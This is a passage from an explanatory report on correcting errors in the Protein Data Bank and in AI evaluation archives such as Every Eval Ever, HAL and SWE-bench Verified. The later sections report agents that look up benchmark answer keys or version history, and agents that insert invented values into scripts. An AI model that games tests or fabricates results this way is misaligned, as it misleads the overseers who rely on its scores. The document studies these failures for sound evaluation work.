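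For their first large test, Joosten and colleagues considered X-ray entries with a resolution of 2.7 Å or better. In early 2007 the archive had structure factors for 20,889 of these. They excluded 4,082 because the files did not usefully mark which reflections were held out, so they could not calculate an independent R-free. An archive of AI evaluation results would have a similar gap if its records did not show which questions the evaluators had used for tuning.

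That left 16,807 entries. The work would have taken one processor about 17 years, but a network of European computing centres finished it in four months. The software produced usable results for 15,034 entries, and in 10,046 of them (67 per cent) R-free was lower than originally reported. About 90 per cent of structures from 1995–97 improved, compared with just over 60 per cent of those from 2004–06.

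This first version did not rebuild anything, and atoms typically moved by only tenths of an ångström. Much of the gain came from modelling groups of atoms as rigid bodies that move together. Without this, only 53 per cent of structures improved, usually by very little. The atom positions did get better, however, with improved Ramachandran scores at every resolution and fewer clashes. These improvements are stronger evidence than the lower R-free, because the software had used R-free to choose between candidates.

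The 2012 version, which did rebuild, lowered R-free by an average of 0.018 in a random sample of 12,000 structures. It removed more than 200,000 water molecules, added 57,000 missing side chains and flipped about 7,000 pieces of backbone. On at least three quality measures, 85 per cent of the structures got better and 6 per cent got worse. By then the project had attempted more than 53,000 entries, and fewer than 900 had proved unusable. *Avoiding pitfalls when modelling ligands in macromolecular crystallography* (Smart, Sharff and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as covering all the archive's X-ray structures, although it can refit only those with structure factors.

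### What automatic refitting misses

Refinement makes small adjustments, so it rarely undoes a large mistake. In *Re-refinement from deposited X-ray data can deliver improved models*, Joosten, Womack and colleagues (2009) repaired five refitted structures by hand to find out what the first version of the refitting software had missed. In entry 1lf2, the software had lowered R-free by 0.056. The team then removed 84 doubtful water molecules and found that one amino acid recorded as lysine fitted the density better as arginine. In 1zcs, a software fault had made the program treat iron atoms as nitrogen.

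The software can fail to correct errors in matching the sequence to the density. *Sequence-assignment validation in protein crystal structure models with checkMySequence* (Chojnowski, 2023) examines 5yzv, the structure of a propeller-shaped protein with seven similar blades. In three of the five copies in the crystal's repeating unit, the model was partly rotated, which put stretches of the sequence in the wrong blades. PDB-REDO left R-free at 0.259 and raised the clashscore from 27 to 36. Chojnowski replaced the faulty copies with a correctly aligned AlphaFold prediction and refined the model again, which reduced R-free to 0.204 and the clashscore to 4. Such errors seem uncommon, as Chojnowski's program found plausible ones in 70 of 10,000 crystal structures.

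*A Critical Look at the Crystal Structures of cAMP-Dependent Protein Kinases* (Wlodawer, Rubach and colleagues, 2025) compared original and refitted structures of protein kinase A, an enzyme that drug developers have studied as a cancer target. PDB-REDO refitted 289 of the archive's 325 crystal structures of the enzyme. Most of the others had no structure factors. Only some of the older structures improved significantly, and a few got worse.

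| Entry | R-free before | R-free after PDB-REDO |
|---|---|---|
| 3e8c | 0.286 | 0.240 |
| 3l9m | 0.240 | 0.205 |
| 3pvb | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| 5n3p | 0.181 | 0.205 |
| 6gzm | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The reported R-free for 3pvb, a structure at 3.3 Å, was 0.290, but recalculation from the deposited files gave 0.340. Wlodawer and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. PDB-REDO barely lowered the recalculated value and left the geometry and the fit to the density as poor as before. In 6gzm, PDB-REDO had deleted almost 800 of the 833 water molecules. The project corrected its version after Wlodawer and colleagues reported the problem.

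The software improved the protein kinase A structures only a little, since most were already better than the archive's average. It improved the structures of other kinases more, but Wlodawer and colleagues found no evidence that the refitted structures led to any new biomedical insight.

### Checking the coronavirus structures

The first structure of a SARS-CoV-2 protein came out in early February 2020, according to *Rapid response to emerging biomedical challenges and threats*, and many laboratories then released structures before publishing papers about them. Andrea Thorn, a crystallographer in Germany, organised the Coronavirus Structural Task Force, which began as 24 researchers in nine time zones. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023) report in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* that the group checked more than 2,000 structures automatically and inspected selected ones by hand.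 The group first blamed the errors it found on haste, but judging by their R values, coronavirus structures fitted their data about as well as others in the archive.

Some checkers concentrated on getting corrections into the archive. Croll, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures*, looked for clearly correctable errors that could affect drug or vaccine design, and found them in seven early structures. New data soon replaced two of these. For the other five, they emailed the depositors an illustrated report and a corrected file, and encouraged them to make the changes themselves.

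One of the five was 6vyo, a structure of the protein that packages the virus's genome. It showed two zinc ions only 2.2 Å apart, which is chemically implausible because both are positively charged. One of them was almost certainly a chloride ion from the zinc chloride in the crystallisation liquid. Automatic validation does not test for this kind of mistake. The archive released the structure on 11 March 2020. Croll and colleagues wrote to the depositor on 24 March, he agreed the next day, and the corrected version came out on 8 April.

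New data confirmed Croll and colleagues' correction to 6w41, a structure of an antibody attached to the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein. They had rebuilt the contact between the two and added a water molecule that the 3.08 Å data could not show. The team that published 6w41 was already finishing a 2.42 Å structure, which agreed with the main corrections and had density where Croll and colleagues had put the water. This replication supports the correction more strongly than another check of the old data would have.

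Errors also spread when researchers use one structure as the starting point for the next. In 6nur, a 2019 structure of an enzyme from the original SARS virus, part of the chain was shifted by nine amino acids relative to the sequence. At least 12 SARS-CoV-2 structures inherited the error, even when their maps were clear enough to reveal it. Gao and colleagues report that most of the entries were corrected after task force members published the details.

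A parallel group of American and Polish crystallographers, including Wlodawer, concentrated on ligands. They published their re-refined structures and hoped the archive would later incorporate them, according to FEBS Network's *Sharpening SARS‐CoV‐2 protein structures for drug design*. Their database now has more than 100 reinterpreted structures. They encouraged the original authors to review and redeposit these, but Smart and colleagues found in 2026 that most had not. Croll and colleagues may have had more success because they picked a few clear errors and usually contacted depositors before the papers came out.

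### Errors in ligands

Crystallographers who add a compound to a crystal expect to see it in the density map, and can mistake something else for it. The 3hnb model includes an inhibitor attached to the blood-clotting protein factor VIII, but Smart and colleagues found that about 11 water molecules explain the density better. Another group had already failed to fit the inhibitor into the same place with three computational methods, and had called for more investigation. The 8ivl model includes cholesterol where the density probably comes from a fatty acid. It also marks three atoms in the cholesterol's rigid rings as absent, which makes no physical sense.

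To avoid such mistakes, Smart and colleagues recommend building a rival structure model in which water, buffer or other likely molecules fill the site, and accepting the ligand only if it fits better. They tried this on a good structure, 4tzt, as a control. The reported ligand had a correlation of 0.95 with the density, compared with 0.82 for polyethylene glycol, a common additive. A closely related compound, lacking only a chlorine atom and a methyl group, also fitted well overall, but it left strong unexplained density where the missing atoms belonged.

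A single score for fit can miss errors like these. RCSB PDB's website rates the ligands in 3hnb and 8ivl as poor but gives no warning about 1udt, which contains the drug sildenafil (Viagra). The drug's correlation with the density is 0.95, but one of its rings has an unlikely shape. Refinement improved the ring but left a methyl group pointing the wrong way, so Smart and colleagues had to move it by hand. PDB-REDO does not refit ligands.

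### Why corrections fail to reach users

The archive corrects its own descriptions of entries. By 2012 the PDB-REDO team had reported more than 800 fixable errors, mostly in annotation, and the archive soon dealt with most of them. But only the depositors can revise an entry's atom positions, and until 2017 any such revision received a new accession code, which discouraged improvements. In July 2019 the archive announced the system of numbered versions that Croll and colleagues encouraged depositors to use.

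Many depositors still leave errors in place. Gao and colleagues think that authors fear for their reputations once they have published a paper. Terwilliger and Bricogne add that the person who solved the structure has often moved to another job. Smart and colleagues have helped several depositors update their entries, but say that depositors often don't answer their emails.

Anyone else who wants to put a correction in the archive must first publish it in a peer-reviewed journal, and researchers have little incentive to write such a paper. The new version gets its own code, so the archive then has two entries based on the same data. RCSB PDB's website links the original to the new version, but the European branch's website and the original's data file do not. A researcher who downloads thousands of files will therefore not see the link.

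Smart and colleagues compare the ways in which scientists have reported errors:

| Way of reporting the error | Can readers of the original paper find out? | Is the correction in the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| Help the depositors update the entry | yes | yes, in place of the original |
| Deposit a reinterpretation | yes | yes, beside the original |
| Put the corrected structure in a paper's supplementary files | yes | no |
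| Describe the error and cite the original paper | yes, with a citation search | no |
| Describe the error and give only the accession code | not easily | no |

In 2009, Joosten and colleagues used the fourth method for 3d0b, a structure of the protein Hsp90 with an inhibitor. They reported that the deposited measurements came from a crystal with a different inhibitor. Seventeen years later, the entry was still uncorrected. Smart and colleagues identified the likely inhibitor from the density and found it in another structure by the same laboratory. Smart and colleagues plan to ask the depositors of the faulty entries in their study for help correcting them, and to deposit their own versions if that fails.

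### The case for keeping the original

There are good reasons not to let other people overwrite an entry. A paper describes one particular set of atom positions, and even a simple refit changes all of them slightly, so readers need the original to check the paper's claims. Many users also lack the expertise to choose between several versions, and no single measure can rank the versions reliably. If PDB-REDO had automatically replaced 6gzm, users would have received a structure with most of its water missing.

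A repository of AI evaluation results would face the same choice if someone regraded saved transcripts with a better grader. If it overwrote the old score, readers could no longer check earlier papers that cited it. If it kept the old score without a link to the new one, people would go on using a number that others knew to be wrong.

Terwilliger and Bricogne argue that ordinary version control can prevent most of the confusion. In 2014 they proposed that the Protein Data Bank keep both the original structures and later reinterpretations, with enough information for users to choose between them. Gao and colleagues suggest letting other scientists submit corrections through the archive and letting the original authors answer or accept them with little effort.

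## Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of AI evaluation results

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a public archive of AI evaluation results that keeps conflicting results side by side. It is the nearest AI counterpart to the Protein Data Bank, although deposits are voluntary. It belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who study how AI is evaluated. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* traces the project to a workshop at a 2024 machine-learning conference. Its leaders include researchers at IBM, the Technical University of Munich and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

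By 4 May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had converted these results from 31 formats. The true number of models is lower because different spellings of a name, such as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", count as separate models. Many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

### What a record contains

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) reproduces a typical record. In April 2026 the software company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

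| Block | What it describes | Writer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | who ran the test and where the result came from | Writer, an outside evaluator |
| AI model | which model, and how the evaluator ran it | Kimi K2 Thinking, run with the program SGLang |
| Configuration | settings for generating the answers | empty |
| Results | the score and how to read it | accuracy of 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

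The score corresponds to 167 correct answers. The results block also records whether higher is better, since 0.31 would be a good score on a test of toxic language but a poor one on a coding test. The configuration block can hold settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum answer length. Writer left the block empty, so anyone repeating the test from this record would have to guess the settings.

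The fifth block is an optional file of item-level outputs, with one line per question. Each line can hold the prompt, the model's output, the correct answer and the score, or the full transcript if the model acted as an agent. This file is the closest equivalent to structure factors, because outsiders can use it to regrade the answers. The main record can store the file's checksum, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

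### Converters and validation

Few evaluators would retype their results into a new format, so the project provides converters for three widely used harnesses: HELM from Stanford University, the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute. Contributors have also written converters that copy results from public leaderboards.

Converters can introduce errors. Batzner and colleagues explain that if EleutherAI's harness logged no numerical score for a question, the converter enters a score of zero and marks the answer wrong. A simple average therefore treats missing scores as wrong answers, although a careful user could tell them apart by checking the original fields, which the converter also saves.

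Validation software checks the format of each submitted record, confirms that any accompanying files exist, and warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. The software does not recalculate the score from the item-level file, whereas the Protein Data Bank's software does recalculate R-free. It also does not compare the score with other scores for the same model.

### Corrections and retractions

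Nobody can edit a record once the repository has accepted it, because changing it could invalidate analyses that have already used it. To correct a mistake, a contributor would submit a new record, and the two records would link to each other. The maintainers would mark a faulty record as retracted and give a reason, rather than delete it. These rules were still a proposal in May 2026, and nobody had yet disputed a record.

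Unlike in the Protein Data Bank, anyone who downloaded the original record would see a link to its correction, and critics can submit a competing result without first publishing a paper.

The maintainers do not decide which of two valid runs is right. Batzner and colleagues imagine an agent's developers complaining that a leaderboard tested the agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, flag it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new record. Readers would know about the disagreement but would have to judge it themselves.

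### Accepting partial records

Contributors can leave most fields blank and often do. The figures below give each of the 31 formats equal weight, so a small, well-documented leaderboard counts as much as a source with 160,000 results.

| Field | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark data | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
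| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

The inference platform, the online service that ran the model, is missing or marked "unknown" in more than 98 per cent of individual results.

The project required few fields because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from the repository. They checked whether each one reported the temperature and the maximum answer length and, for agents, also details such as the limits on each attempt. At least one of these was missing in 96.5 per cent of cases, so a rule requiring them all would have left 1,763 combinations.

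The wwPDB could refuse structures without structure factors because journals required an accession code. Evaluators need no such code from Every Eval Ever, so its maintainers lack this leverage. The repository has still grown far faster than the Protein Data Bank did when deposition was voluntary, mainly because contributors can copy published scores without the evaluators' help. They cannot copy settings and outputs that evaluators never published, so the repository resembles the Protein Data Bank of the early 1990s, which held many structures but much less of the experimental data behind them.

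Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence, such as keeping the questions and answers in an item-level file out of developers' training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to hold back details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. These concerns rarely justify leaving out the model's temperature setting.

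### Why scores for the same test disagree

The LLaMA 65B puzzle came to light in 2023, before the repository existed. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test was far below the one its developers had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that graded the same multiple-choice questions in different ways:

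- The original code, from the benchmark's creators, looks only at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and picks the highest.
- HELM has the model generate its answer, so the correct letter must beat every other word the model might produce.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text.

Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives B a probability of 20 per cent, each of the other letters less, and the irrelevant word "Zygote" 30 per cent. The original code would mark the model right, and HELM would mark it wrong. The result from EleutherAI's harness would depend on the wording of the four answers.

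| AI model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The choice of program changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Falcon 40B beat both LLaMA models on EleutherAI's harness but lost to both on the other two. Contributors later changed that harness to match the original code. Every Eval Ever has a field for the harness, so a reader could now spot the likely cause of the change in ranking if the contributor had filled it in.

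Sometimes the calculation differs only in its last step. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and researchers use it to see how much a model suffers when they compress it. Lower values are better. The formula is

perplexity = e^(L/N)

where L is the model's total prediction error over the text and N is the length of the text. Some programs measure the length in words and others in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error gives Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who compared the word figure for a compressed model with the token figure for the original would greatly overestimate the damage. No fixed conversion would help, because models divide text differently. For another model, OPT 6.7B, the two figures are 10.86 and 12.29.

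An agent's score can depend more on its scaffold than on its model. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent with the Claude Code scaffold, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 per cent. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.1 scored higher, at 51.1 per cent compared with 42.2 per cent for Opus 4.5.

Reuel and colleagues looked for disagreements across the whole collection. Where more than one organisation had reported a comparable score, the scores differed by over 5 per cent of the scale in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of these may be false alarms, because the software has to recognise when differently spelled names refer to the same benchmark, and in a sample it identified only 77 per cent of benchmarks correctly. The largest gap they mention is for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 20.9 and 61.8 per cent. Llama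 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

### Rerunning HELM

Batzner and colleagues also reran three older open models, Pythia 6.9B, Vicuna 7B and Falcon 7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with the official ones, question by question. They could compare individual questions because HELM's maintainers publish item-level results. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a similar policy of publishing all raw prompts and predictions for a later round of tests.

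Most of the marks agreed, but one benchmark, which tests whether models can tell if two product listings describe the same item, could not be compared. The official run and the new one each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but no question appeared in both. HELM draws its questions from a table using a fixed random seed, which should select the same ones every time, but a newer version of pandas, a data-handling library, had put the table's rows in a different order. Matching questions by ID number would have paired answers to different questions, but the team matched them by content and so noticed the problem.

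On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia's official answers were all blank and scored zero. HELM had set the software to stop at the first line break, and each answer began with one, so the software discarded everything after it. The team's own run used different software to serve the model and produced real answers, which scored low but above zero. Regrading the saved official answers would have given zero again, because the text was lost before grading. The sign error in the MsbA data escaped the usual statistics for a similar reason.

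The item-level records showed the blank answers but not their cause. To find the cause, the team had to search HELM's more detailed files and source code.

The disagreement between runs on a test of factual knowledge was less worrying. For each of the three models, about 92 per cent of the marks agreed. The temperature was set to 1, so the models chose their words partly at random and some disagreement was normal. For example, if a model had a 4 per cent chance of getting each question right, two independent runs would agree on 0.04² + 0.96², or about 92 per cent, of the marks. Without a record of the temperature, a reader might have blamed the disagreement on a fault.

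### Who contributes

About 71 per cent of the results in May 2026 came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research preprints, and another 12 per cent came from Hugging Face. The list of sources includes Google DeepMind, with 108 results, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A listed organisation may not have deposited its own results, since contributors can copy them from public pages. There is no sign that any leading developer regularly deposits its evaluations.

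Developers' own scores also come with less documentation than other people's. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records included 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. Some developers may have published settings that whoever copied their scores left out. But *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, notes that many of OpenAI's published results omit the number of trials or how the company ran the test. It attributes changes in method partly to the chaotic weeks before a launch.

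The EvalEval Coalition hopes to change these habits by making the gaps visible. Its Evaluation Cards website, which displays results from the repository, shows how many of each model's scores have enough documentation for someone to repeat the test. In an example from one of the coalition's guides, 14 of Claude Opus 4.7's 39 scores did. The site does not grade or rank developers on this. Batzner told IBM Research that reporting practices shift once the community sets a new standard.

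The website covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric by November 2026, up from 50,461 in June, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. The share listed without a maximum answer length fell from 95.6 to 77 per cent. A few well-documented new sources could explain that improvement, so evaluators in general may not have changed their habits.

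The amount of safety evaluation is harder to establish because neither project has published a total. None of the 25 most common benchmarks in May was mainly a safety test, although two versions of RewardBench include a safety score. RewardBench tests models that grade other models' answers. By November the website also listed AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, and 311 benchmarks from a safety and security suite called aiXamine. In June, developers were the only source for 0.8 per cent of safety results, compared with 15.1 per cent of agent results. These figures exclude safety tests that developers ran but never published.

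Other groups are building archives of item-level data. OpenEval gives each question its own entry, with the models' responses and statistics. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval* covers 183 models and 84,327 questions from HELM, but has scores for only 37 per cent of the possible model-question pairs. Batzner and colleagues are working with similar projects to add those projects' results to Every Eval Ever.

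### Who pays

Neither Every Eval Ever nor Evaluation Cards lists a dedicated funder, whereas the Protein Data Bank gets most of its money from governments. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the EvalEval Coalition, according to its page, and volunteers run Evaluation Cards. Individual researchers have their own grants from sources including the US National Science Foundation, a German ministry, Google and OpenAI. Substantial contributors to Every Eval Ever can become co-authors of its papers.

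The financial case for preserving AI results is also weaker than the case for preserving protein structures. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all 230,000 evaluations would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, or at most about $1.60 each, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of determining a protein structure again. Their estimate assumes short questions and answers and leaves out agents, human grading and failed runs, so the true figure would be much higher. If the developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can repeat its evaluations.

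Under the Evaluation Cards plan, if fewer than two active volunteer maintainers remain, the project will make only security and correctness fixes until it finds more.

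## Rereading agent transcripts and benchmark answer keys

Every Eval Ever can store an agent's full transcript, but its software does not examine what the agent did. A team led from Princeton University has examined what agents did for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine AI models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000.

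The team shares all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. It encrypts them to keep scrapers from collecting the benchmarks' questions and answers as training data, but anyone can decrypt the logs with a script from the leaderboard's website.

### How a language model searched the transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. They used Docent, a program that uses a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-5) to check each transcript against written criteria called rubrics. The rubrics covered failures to follow instructions, failed use of tools, recovery from errors, double-checking, obstacles in the test environment, and cheating.

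The team started with a simple question for each rubric and refined it into a step-by-step procedure. On AssistantBench, which gives agents web research tasks, the rubric for failed tool use applies when an agent fails at the same action at least twice in a row without changing its approach. One agent met this criterion when it clicked the same spot three times trying to close a pop-up.

People then read some of the flagged transcripts to measure precision, the share of flags that were right.

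| Benchmark | What the rubric looked for | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | broken instructions | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | double-checking | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench | broken instructions | 36 | 0.94 |

They did not measure recall, the share of real cases that GPT-5 found, because that would have required reading many long transcripts that GPT-5 had not flagged. They also did not report precision for the cheating rubric, so the true number of shortcuts in these transcripts could be higher or lower than GPT-5's count. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly agreed with GPT-5 on one AssistantBench rubric, but two language models may miss the same things.

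### What the agents had done

In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent came across the benchmark's answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across the dataset in web search results, opened it and found the answer. Kapoor and colleagues describe three cases in which the agent found an answer, and in two of them it continued the task without using it.

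Some agents made up results. When DeepSeek V3 could not get a script to work on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, it edited the file and inserted its own values. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash was supposed to calculate a set of numbers but returned a table of zeros. Checking only the final answer can't distinguish an invented number from a calculated one if the invented number happens to be right.

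The most serious fault was in the test itself. TAU-bench Airline simulates customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and its official repository includes a scaffold that first shows the AI model some worked examples. A search with Docent revealed that these examples included questions from the test. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and discarded them all. The file containing the examples was public, unlike the program behind the MsbA error, so anyone could have compared the examples with the test questions.

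Transcripts also show differences between failures that all score zero. One agent on TAU-bench charged a customer $2,010 on the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000. An agent that gave up without charging anything would also have scored zero.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled when Claude Code replaced HAL's scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes both the model and Claude Code, told the HAL team about the higher score and about faults in the grading. The team checked for three days and agreed with him. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that correcting nine tasks raised the score from 78 to 95 per cent, and that the team declared the benchmark solved. The change of scaffold added about twice as many points as the corrections.

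The team removed one of the nine tasks because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. People who read the agent's answers to the other eight judged them correct. Some of the questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. Others had a fault in the accepted range of answers, which the team had calculated as a 95 per cent prediction interval from three runs of its own. If the three runs gave 71.2, 71.4 and 71.6, the interval would run from about 70.4 to 72.4. But if all three gave exactly 71.4, the interval would have no width, and an agent that reported 71.40001 would fail.

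The team ran every task by hand before releasing the benchmark but still missed these faults. At the time, the best agents scored about 20 per cent, so a few correct answers marked wrong did not stand out among the many real failures. The faults became noticeable only once an agent could complete nearly all the other tasks.

### The case for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators cannot trust an agent's score without examining how the agent achieved it. The score may misstate what the agent can do, fail to predict how useful the agent will be in practice, or hide dangerous behaviour.

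Their main example is again TAU-bench Airline. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones that more capable agents failed more often. After manual checks, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had an error in the database or the grading. They then recalculated the share of tasks that each of 13 agents got right in all five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, which means the agents almost never passed a faulty task all five times.

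A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same tasks by hand. Kirgis and colleagues compared their own verdicts with that team's and with those of two AI models.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The AI models found nearly all the faults but raised many false alarms. Their precision was lower than in the HAL study, probably because deciding whether a task is fair takes more judgement than noticing that an agent broke an instruction. The comparison also has no ground truth. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after seeing a first set of automatic results, which may have made the manual and automatic results more similar.

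Evaluators might reply that this is an argument for better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle, but think nobody can foresee every shortcut in a long, open-ended task. CORE-Bench's grading errors support this view, because they occurred despite careful testing in advance. But a simple comparison of two files would have revealed the leaked TAU-bench examples before anyone ran an agent.

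Another objection is that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. This seems right for the AssistantBench look-ups. Finding a published answer key on Hugging Face takes some skill at searching, but a real customer's question has no such key. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on TAU-bench, although simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules.

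One objection is that the AI models reading the logs also make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. Of the objections, this is the one that Kirgis and colleagues' own figures support most. Having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times can also be expensive, and the money might be better spent on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely teaches an evaluator more than extra runs would. That is plausible for clear-cut behaviour. But when GPT-5 judged whether tasks were fair, it flagged 35 of the 50, so people would still have had to check most of the benchmark.

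In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators decide the purpose of an analysis before starting. Kirgis and colleagues explain that the purpose determines which errors an evaluator can tolerate. An evaluator looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, must not miss a case but can tolerate false alarms, because people can quickly dismiss them. An evaluator measuring how often agents cheat has to control both false alarms and missed cases.

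### SWE-bench Verified

Until early 2026, developers routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they released a model. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the model receives a real software project and a description of a fault, and has to fix the code. The harness then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the fault is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. The answer key is therefore a set of tests written for one particular human solution.

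OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad tasks from an older benchmark, and three software engineers reviewed each task. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. The counts below follow from OpenAI's percentages.

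| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task from the first group, the tests import a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. A task from the second group came from a change that fixed three faults, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

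OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's difficult tasks and found 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent, faulty. The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly reported that at least 59.4 per cent of all the benchmark's tasks were flawed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, which is still well above the 5 to 10 per cent that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

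OpenAI chose tasks that a model tended to fail, and the rubric for faulty TAU-bench tasks likewise covered only failed runs. Such audits find correct answers marked wrong but overlook bad answers marked right, so their corrections nearly always raise scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite some evidence of bad answers being marked right, from a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. Many of those solutions worked but were badly written.

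### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the benchmark's problems or solutions. The tasks come from 12 popular open-source projects, and AI developers train models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new setting called "edit_only", which the description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and it added one to its solution.

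To test whether its own and other developers' models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official solution, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details they could only have known from training. Gemini recited one task's description and exact solution when given only the task's identification number.

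These examples show that each model had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite, so readers cannot tell from the examples how much contamination raised any model's score. The company also says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures.

Agents could cheat on the same benchmark more directly, because a project's version history can include the human fix. Kirgis and colleagues report that some agents found it there during the test. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access in its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Those precautions stop an agent from looking up the answer, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

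OpenAI stood to gain from abandoning the benchmark because, as The Decoder points out, contamination can make rival models, especially open ones, look better than they are. But OpenAI had made the dataset itself, and it included its own model among the contaminated ones. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* argues that both benchmarks are prone to errors in grading solutions, though Cognition sells coding agents and was launching a competing test.

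### Humanity's Last Exam

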